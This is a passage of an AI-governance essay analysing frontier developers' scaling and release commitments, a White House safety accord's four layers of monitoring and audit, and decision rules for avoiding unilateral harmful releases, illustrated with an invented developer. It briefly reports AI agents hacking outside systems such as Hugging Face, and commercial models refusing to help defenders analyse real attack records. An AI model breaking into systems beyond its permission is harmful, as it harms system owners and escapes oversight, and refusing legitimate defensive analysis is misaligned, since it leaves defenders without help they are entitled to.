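The two sets differ considerably. For example, one threshold concerns AI that could replace the few experts able to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to more kinds of use. It also plans to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon. Under the industry-wide recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its products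 nor the theft of its models' weights would make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. That would probably require enough security to keep out well-funded attackers.

Another threshold concerns AI that automates research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and submit its risk report to at least one outside reviewer. The recommendation is much more demanding, as a developer should also show that even insiders with full access, including its chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

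GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to at least its current level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Its commitment to the stronger standard that it thinks the danger calls for has become conditional.

Anthropic has also made "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. This resembles a moral norm of restraint, because a group standard would govern the company's conduct. But if five companies all made this promise, none would have to act first, and all five could keep it without ever adopting the standard. One company that wrongly thought the standard harmful could prevent it from taking effect, as with a joint pause that needs everyone to take part.

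Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument concerns a race more than honest mistakes about V, and it is stronger for scaling decisions than for release decisions. A company that stops training may soon know less than its rivals about the most dangerous systems, whereas a company that withholds a finished model loses revenue but can still study the model.

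OpenAI has a clause that works in the opposite direction, allowing it to weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

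Google DeepMind describes the same problem without giving itself the same explicit permission. Google DeepMind (2025) called security against the theft of models a "collective-action problem", since one company's precautions do society much less good if others don't take them. In the current version of its framework, published in April 2026, the company extends the point to other safeguards, writing that its adoption of certain measures would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This describes what safeguards achieve and does not by itself commit the company to keeping or relaxing them. According to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks in the same version, so it evidently did not treat the point as a reason to wait for everyone else. The review's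 main complaint is that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Following the least cautious company

Under the principle of conformity, if only one of five companies favours a release, it gives weight to the four that oppose it. A clause like OpenAI's lets the four change their conduct in response to the one. If removing a certain safeguard is worth −1 and five naive companies each decide whether to remove it, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one does, and on average 0.8 do. If the others all follow the first company to remove it, the chance that at least one does stays the same, but the average number rises to 2.9.

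A rival's decision to release is some evidence that the release is safe, so a defender of the clause could call it a form of epistemic deference. But a company that reasons this way should also treat the restraint of other companies as evidence that the release is unsafe. If one of five naive companies goes ahead and the other four hold back, the chance that the initiative is good is only about 11%, using the same prior as in the action threshold calculation.

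A better defence is that the rival may already have done the damage. If attackers can get everything they want from an unprotected model, safeguards on a second model inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone. OpenAI's condition about overall risk seems designed for this case. The defence fails if the second model is more capable, cheaper or easier to reach than the first. Under the clause, OpenAI judges whether this is true of its own product.

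The requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards in one step. It wouldn't prevent a gradual decline across the industry, because a third company with a similar clause could cite OpenAI's new level as a reason to lower its own.

A clause that followed the principle would let a company relax a safeguard when most of its peers had seen the evidence and judged that the safeguard did more harm than good. A careless release could prompt those peers to reconsider the safeguard, but it would not settle whether the safeguard did more harm than good.

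### Steps that do not wait for rivals

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but made limits on the rate of progress depend on coordination with others. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that evening, and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would require a sacrifice but thought it worth making.

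*Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes one concrete change that came with Altman's promise not to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", or safety arguments, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman said that older frameworks had focused on the release of finished models and had not covered what happens during development.

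This moves OpenAI's scrutiny to the decision to scale, where developers have much less to guide them. But Altman's refusal to wait for Congress does not commit OpenAI to act before its rivals do, and he did not name a date, a limit or a capability at which OpenAI would stop. A company can write a safety case and still start its training run on schedule. Developers could deliberate together over OpenAI's safety cases if it shared them beforehand. If it keeps them private, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it has written them.

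Altman also said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) reports this in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and also that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Postponing the sale may spare the company some pressure from the stock market, but private investors also want a return.

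Anthropic took a more specific step on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November to January. The delay applies to a more powerful generation that Anthropic has yet to release, and its current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

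Anthropic also reassigned staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Amodei explained the delay by saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In the basic model, the company raised its action threshold. An actor that reasons from the decisive case does the same, but Amodei cited the company's own standards and did not mention what its rivals thought of the training run. The delay therefore resembles epistemic deference in its effect, though perhaps not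 in its reasoning.

Anthropic would clearly break this promise by starting before January. But it could start in January without breaking the promise, even if security had hardly improved, because the company alone decides whether it is satisfied. If it published a list of the improvements it considers necessary, outsiders would have something to check.

The second measure is a pause on releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up with development. The pause lasts until the company's filters against misuse improve. Offering a new frontier model to the public before then would break the pause, but giving a few chosen customers access might not, since the pause covers only general release.

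The third measure is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company decides which models advance the frontier, so it could avoid the wait by classing a model as a minor improvement. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally, but evaluators working in its offices might notice a breach.

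Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise its November measures over time. Even a formal policy can change quickly. The change log of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes every month, and Anthropic has always presented the policy as one it would keep updating. But it also lets the company remove a promise from the policy before acting against it.

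Amodei's strongest-sounding promise rests on his belief that AI can be built safely. He writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is how a naive actor decides, because the company's conduct depends entirely on its own estimate. If Anthropic were the most optimistic developer, it would be the last to stop. Outsiders also could not show that it had broken the promise, since they would have to prove what its leaders believed.

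### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of its training run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic is continuing its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods in November and December and use them in the run that starts in January.

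This estimate measures only one benefit of waiting. Anthropic's main stated purpose was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and six weeks of work by many additional people could achieve that even if the wait barely delayed the arrival of equally capable models. But the estimate shows that the delay gives governments, rivals and the public hardly any extra time to prepare.

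The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply again to each new generation. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these estimated delays are the middle of very wide ranges.

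Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed this by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei has compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, but Gould and Bostock find the effect modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

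In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the wait Anthropic has adopted would add about a tenth of a year, and the 60-day version about a third of a year. Other measures in Amodei's plan might provide the rest.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 when the driver needed to stop. He now puts the proposed speed at 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each would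 add up to 84 days.

The comparison with a car holds only if the danger is close and slowing down does little to reveal it. Amodei thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal about how alignment fails, which was not true when people first proposed a pause in 2023. If he is right, time spent studying models is more useful now than it would have been then, but that is also a reason to want more than 14 days.

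### Shared statements and the White House accord

The employees' petition for an international framework, published in July as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures at first and 1,386 by a later count. The signatories think AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their signatures do not commit their employers to anything. Ilya Sutskever said the effort would work only if it was international and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

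The signatories include people who make scaling decisions, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The signatures could make imagined votes more accurate, because a developer trying to predict whether its rivals would support a slower pace now has public evidence from people who work at them. The evidence is incomplete, because employees who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign, and it is easier to support developing tools than to support their use against one's own next model.

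On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it as well. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes the problems reported.

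The signatories, which include no Chinese developer, also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings resemble collective deliberation, and they include xAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They would come closer to what the principle requires if companies brought evidence about a particular model to them before deciding whether to release it.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The phrase recalls the moral norm of restraint, but the four layers do not include a group rule for deciding whether a company may act. Without breaking its word, a company could put all four in place, receive a good report from its auditor and then release a model that the other five signatories considered harmful.

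The accord could still reduce the curse by making each company's judgment more accurate. If better monitoring and auditing halved the errors in all five companies' estimates, the chance that at least one wrongly made a release worth −1 would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%. No one has shown that the four layers would have an effect this large, and they are designed more to find dangers than to measure benefits. But a company can adopt them without giving up any control over its products, which makes them easier to accept than a vote.

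A company would clearly break the accord if it had no outside auditor or if its board committee received no reports. The penalty would mostly be damage to its reputation, since the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Newsroom America, a commentary in *Newsweek* argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

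News from the same day gives some support to the sceptics. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If so, someone at OpenAI had noticed the danger, and the company failed in how it responded to the warning. A board committee might have prevented that, but only if it was strong enough to do more than receive another report.

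### Doubts about motive, and the problem of China

Critics of Anthropic also question whether its restraint is sincere. In the discussion below StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asks whether the company has just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway, in which case it would give up little by delaying. Another replies that a false public statement would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it, and a third points to the transfer of researchers as a real sacrifice. The transfers are the best evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to appear to pause would have had no reason to take senior people away from building its models.

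Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do the company much harm, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The announcement also came as criticism from people who work on AI safety was growing. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company in the months before, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on such self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

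Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its example leads other companies to improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed, since the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. If those practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, spreading them does not make up for encouraging the race. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place, though a weaker one.

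Another worry is that restraint by American companies will help China. Amodei shares it to some extent. He rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay equals about 12% to 23% of a lead that long. But if the delay postpones new capabilities by only two or three days, it would barely reduce the American lead, though it would also look weak as a safety measure.

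The objection is stronger against a slowdown long enough to matter. Amodei argues that companies could coordinate their pace without giving up the American lead. In Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and supports the three bills Amodei endorses for this purpose.

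Lifland accepts that the lead is limited but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

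Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. If a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei expects, American companies could gain much of that time by restraining themselves and one another. If it would take many years, they would need an agreement that included China.

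## How the three forms fare when some developers do not comply

When Bostrom and colleagues compare their rules, they assume that everyone in the group obeys. AI developers can't assume this, because no company has promised to defer to its rivals' judgment about what to release or train. A developer that adopts one of the rules should expect at least one *holdout*, a competitor that keeps acting on its own estimate.

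The table shows how one holdout affects the chance that at least one developer in a group of five goes ahead. All the figures come from recalculating the 2016 model with independent errors. In the last column, commercial interest also raises the holdout's estimate by one unit.

| Rule | All five comply, V = −1 | All five comply, V = +1 | One holdout, V = −1 | One holdout, V = +1 | One biased holdout, V = −1 |
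|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | over 99.9% | 57.8% | over 99.9% | 74.9% |
| Action threshold of 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% | 21.3% | 98.5% | 53.2% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 29.2% | 97.5% | 57.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 17.0% | 98.1% | 50.7% |
| Pooling all evidence | 1.3% | 98.7% | 17.8% | 99.6% | 51.1% |

In the holdout columns, the other four developers go ahead after a vote only if at least three of them are in favour, and when they pool evidence they average their own four estimates. The tallest developer is one of the four. If the holdout were the tallest, it would decide under the rule anyway, and the chance of going ahead at V = −1 would stay at 15.9%.

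### What one holdout changes

At V = −1 a holdout wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time, and the other four cannot bring the total below that. The large differences between voting, pooling and the action threshold therefore shrink, with all three between 17% and 21%. Voting is even slightly safer than pooling, but only because requiring three votes out of four is stricter than requiring three out of five.

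The four developers who comply still cut the chance of a bad release from 57.8% to about a third of that. They would lose this reduction if they treated the holdout as a reason to go back to their own estimates. A promise to hold back only if everyone else does would therefore return the chance to 57.8%.

A biased holdout is a much bigger problem. If commercial interest raises its estimate by one unit, it goes ahead half the time, even if the other four always abstain. The four would then gain more from changing the holdout's incentives, for instance through liability or regulation, than from improving their own procedure.

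A developer that complies alone achieves less, but its restraint rarely blocks a good release. If it abstains while the other four act naively, the chance of a bad release falls from 57.8% to 49.9%, and the chance that a good one goes ahead stays above 99.9%. The effect is larger in a small group. With only two developers, one abstaining lowers the chance of a bad release from 29.2% to 15.9%.

Each further developer that complies helps more than the one before. If naive developers adopt the threshold of 1.13 one at a time, the chance of a bad release falls from 57.8% to 50.7%, 42.4%, 32.7%, 21.3% and finally 8.0%. The first to comply lowers the chance by 7 points and the last by 13. Complying is therefore worthwhile even for a developer that starts alone, and persuading the last one to join is worth a lot of effort.

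Developers that know about a naive holdout should become more cautious, because its restraint is stronger evidence against a release than the restraint of a developer with a threshold of 1.13. Solving the threshold equation again with one naive member gives a threshold of about 1.42 for the other four. If they use it, the chance of a bad release is 18.4% instead of 21.3%, and the chance of a good one is 96.9%.

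Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a group should give a vote to a member that intends to ignore the result. In the five-developer case, the chance of release is 17.0% whether or not the holdout votes. If the holdout is in favour, it releases anyway, and if it is against, the others need three of their four votes whether or not it votes. But giving the holdout a vote raises the chance that the others join in a bad release from 1.4% to 3.1%. The group therefore has a practical reason to exclude it, in addition to fairness.

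### What a developer can begin alone

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one party can make alone from those that need the consent of several, and unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. It suggests that unilateral, unconditional commitments may be the easiest to make, since a party needs only a way to change its own incentives or options.

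A developer can adopt the action threshold immediately, without telling anyone, and if a rival defects, the developer loses only the protection of that rival's restraint. It can also imagine a vote or defer to a public authority by itself, but a real vote and the tallest-decides rule both need other developers to take part.

Collective deliberation falls in between. A developer acting alone can publish its evidence, which may improve its rivals' estimates, but it learns nothing unless they reply.

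Deliberation has one advantage over voting, because a developer that refuses to be bound by a vote might still agree to listen to the others. Suppose it makes its own decision but gives the average of the other four developers' estimates as much weight as its own. Its chance of wrongly going ahead then falls from 15.9% to 3.7%.

Pooling is more vulnerable to a dishonest company than majority voting is. If one of five companies exaggerates its estimate by three units and everyone follows the average, the group wrongly goes ahead 18.6% of the time. Under a majority vote, a dishonest company can do no more than always vote yes, which raises the rate from 3.1% to 12.1%. Pooling therefore requires somewhat more trust than voting, and companies that pool should check one another's evidence.

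### Releasing a model with dangerous cyber abilities

Tarn, an invented developer, has a new model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Four rivals have comparable models. Tarn estimates the value of a public release at 1.3, where 1 is the size of a typical error in such estimates. Tarn doesn't yet know its rivals' estimates, which are 0.3, −0.4, −0.9 and −1.2.

Under collective deliberation, Tarn gives the rivals its test results, its safety argument and its account of the benefits, and hears their replies. It should also hear from outside testers. In a real case described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability, and it planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Tarn waits until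 the rivals have repeated the important tests, which might take six weeks, and then makes its own decision. The average of the five estimates is −0.18, so Tarn holds back. If the rival whose estimate is 0.3 goes ahead, Tarn has no reason to revise its estimate of V, because it already knew what that rival thought.

Epistemic deference leads to a different decision if Tarn has to imagine its rivals' opinions. Its staff work through the procedure for the decisive case, and Tarn decides alone. Its estimate of 1.3 is above the threshold of 1.13, so it releases the model. The combined evidence is against release, but Tarn can't see it. If Tarn knows that one of its rivals is a holdout, the threshold rises to 1.42, and Tarn waits until it has better tests or learns what the others think, with no fixed end date. If the holdout goes ahead, Tarn learns only that the holdout's estimate was above zero.

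Under a moral norm of restraint, Tarn asks for a vote on whether any of the five may offer this capability to the public. Only Tarn and the rival at 0.3 are in favour, so the group refuses. Tarn complies, although it still thinks the release would do good. The refusal could last 90 days, which is how long security researchers usually withhold a newly found software flaw while the vendor fixes it. Commey lists events that should reopen such a decision early, including new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs and a failure to deliver promised protections. If a rival goes ahead, Tarn calls a new vote but follows the old result until the group has voted.

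Tarn can use the waiting time to protect people. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a laboratory that chooses when attackers and defenders get a new AI model. Attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. A public release strengthens both sides at once, but attackers still have less to do. An embargo keeps both sides on the previous generation. Defenders do best when they get the model first. The paper cites Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

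This result depends partly on estimates of AI capabilities that a panel of language models supplied. It also leaves out the chance that attackers obtain an equivalent model from somewhere else during the wait, which Commey includes. If defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and public release follows after a time τ, the chance that a typical defender finishes first is

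μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, a 90-day head start succeeds about 42% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. No head start succeeds more than about 72% of the time. Faster patching would raise this limit, so Tarn should spend part of the wait helping defenders install patches for the flaws the model finds.

Early access for defenders is also a release decision, because the chosen partners may leak or misuse the model. Tarn should apply the same rule to it as to the public release. Rivals that oppose a public release may well support the narrower one.

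### Starting a much larger training run

A year later, Tarn considers a training run ten times larger than its last. Only one rival has enough chips for a run that size. Tarn values the run at 0.7, and the rival, which has not started one, values it at −0.9.

| | Collective deliberation | Epistemic deference | Moral norm of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tarn does first | Shares its forecasts and safety argument | Records its own estimate and works out the decisive case | Proposes a vote on runs of this size |
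| Whom it hears | The rival, and an evaluator that can see both companies' evidence | Nobody, unless the rival has stated a view | The rival and at least one outsider |
| Who decides | Tarn | Tarn | The voters |
| How long it waits | Until smaller runs have answered the rival's main objections | Until its estimate passes the threshold | Until the refusal expires |
| If the rival starts | Asks what new evidence changed the rival's mind | Treats the start as weak evidence and estimates the value of a second run | Keeps to the refusal and calls a new vote |

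Collective deliberation leads Tarn to wait, because the average of the two estimates is −0.1. Much of the exchange would have to go through the evaluator, since competition law makes it risky for rivals to discuss planned runs directly. Tarn could gather new evidence from smaller runs, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. In August OpenAI had just paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller-scale training and tests gave it more evidence of alignment. These precautions slowed its work, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

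Under epistemic deference, Tarn would start, because the threshold for two developers is 0.54. If Tarn knows the rival is naive, the threshold rises to about 0.84 and Tarn waits. If the rival's chips arrived only last week, neither threshold applies, and Tarn should ask the rival for its opinion instead.

A vote between only two companies gives each a veto. They would approve a bad run (V = −1) 2.5% of the time, but a good one (V = +1) only 70.8%. Adding a third voter with equally good judgment would raise approval of good runs to 93.2% and of bad runs to 6.8%. The third voter could be an outside evaluator or a company that understands the risks but can't afford the run. If the third voter sides with the rival, Tarn must wait. The refusal might last three months, long enough to get results from the smaller runs.

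### What restraint is worth after a rival has acted

If the rival at 0.3 ignores the vote and releases its cyber model, Tarn has to judge what a second release would add, which may differ greatly from the value of the first.

The case against further restraint is that attackers already have what they need. Commey analyses a state adversary that holds an adequate substitute for a laboratory's model. Withholding the model then does nothing to weaken that adversary but leaves defenders worse off. Write h for the yearly harm that defenders could prevent with the model, b for its other yearly benefits and m for the yearly cost of extra misuse by less capable attackers. Let ρ be the discount rate and I the one-time cost of being unable to recall the model. Publishing the weights with safeguards is better than keeping control if

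(b + h − m) / ρ > I

With Commey's illustrative values, defenders would have to prevent harm worth only about 0.08 a year, which is less than half the harm from the extra misuse. If misuse were twice as harmful, they would have to prevent 0.29. The other benefits of release offset the rest of the harm in this example, so a developer that exaggerates them can justify almost any second release.

Defenders can lose a lot when companies hold back. According to Commey, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Tarn's customers might face the same problem if the only unrestricted model belonged to a careless rival. Tarn would also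 lose revenue and, with it, some influence over how the industry behaves.

The argument for continued restraint is that a second release can do harm of its own, since it may be cheaper or easier to use than the first. Commey reports estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, of the cost of running a model through a simulated network attack of fixed length. These were about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM 5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates don't measure success, but a 70-fold difference in price could bring an attack within reach of many more people.

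A second release can also make the first harder to undo. If the rival offers its model through a controlled service, a regulator or public pressure might lead it to withdraw the model. Suppose each company that has released a model would withdraw it with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. A single release would then be withdrawn 60% of the time, but five releases would all be withdrawn only 8% of the time. By holding back, Tarn avoids lowering the chance that every release is withdrawn.

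Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds little risk if it merely copies a capability that is already cheap and accessible, but they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists. A company that says its release will add nothing has therefore often not measured the difference. The clause on careless rivals in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to share information showing that its own safeguards remain stronger. But the framework also requires the internal group that reviews every high-risk release to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore influence which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, even if OpenAI never formally changes its requirements. An internal group advises on both the requirements and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership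 decides.

Restraint is worth least when the rival has published the weights of a model as capable and as cheap as Tarn's. Tarn can then probably do more good by helping defenders. Restraint is worth considerably more when the rival's model is weaker, more expensive or available only through a service. Tarn should then give defenders wider access at once but keep the public release on hold, because the rival has ended the defenders' head start without removing every obstacle for attackers.

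The claim that the harm is already done applies much less well to a training run. When a rival starts one, usually nothing has happened yet outside its data centre. If each run had an independent 2% chance of ending in a catastrophe, a second run would raise the total risk from 2% to almost 4%. The second run would also put pressure on the rival to hurry. If Tarn still decides that it can't stay behind, it could follow Lifland's advice for countries and resume as slowly as it can without losing.
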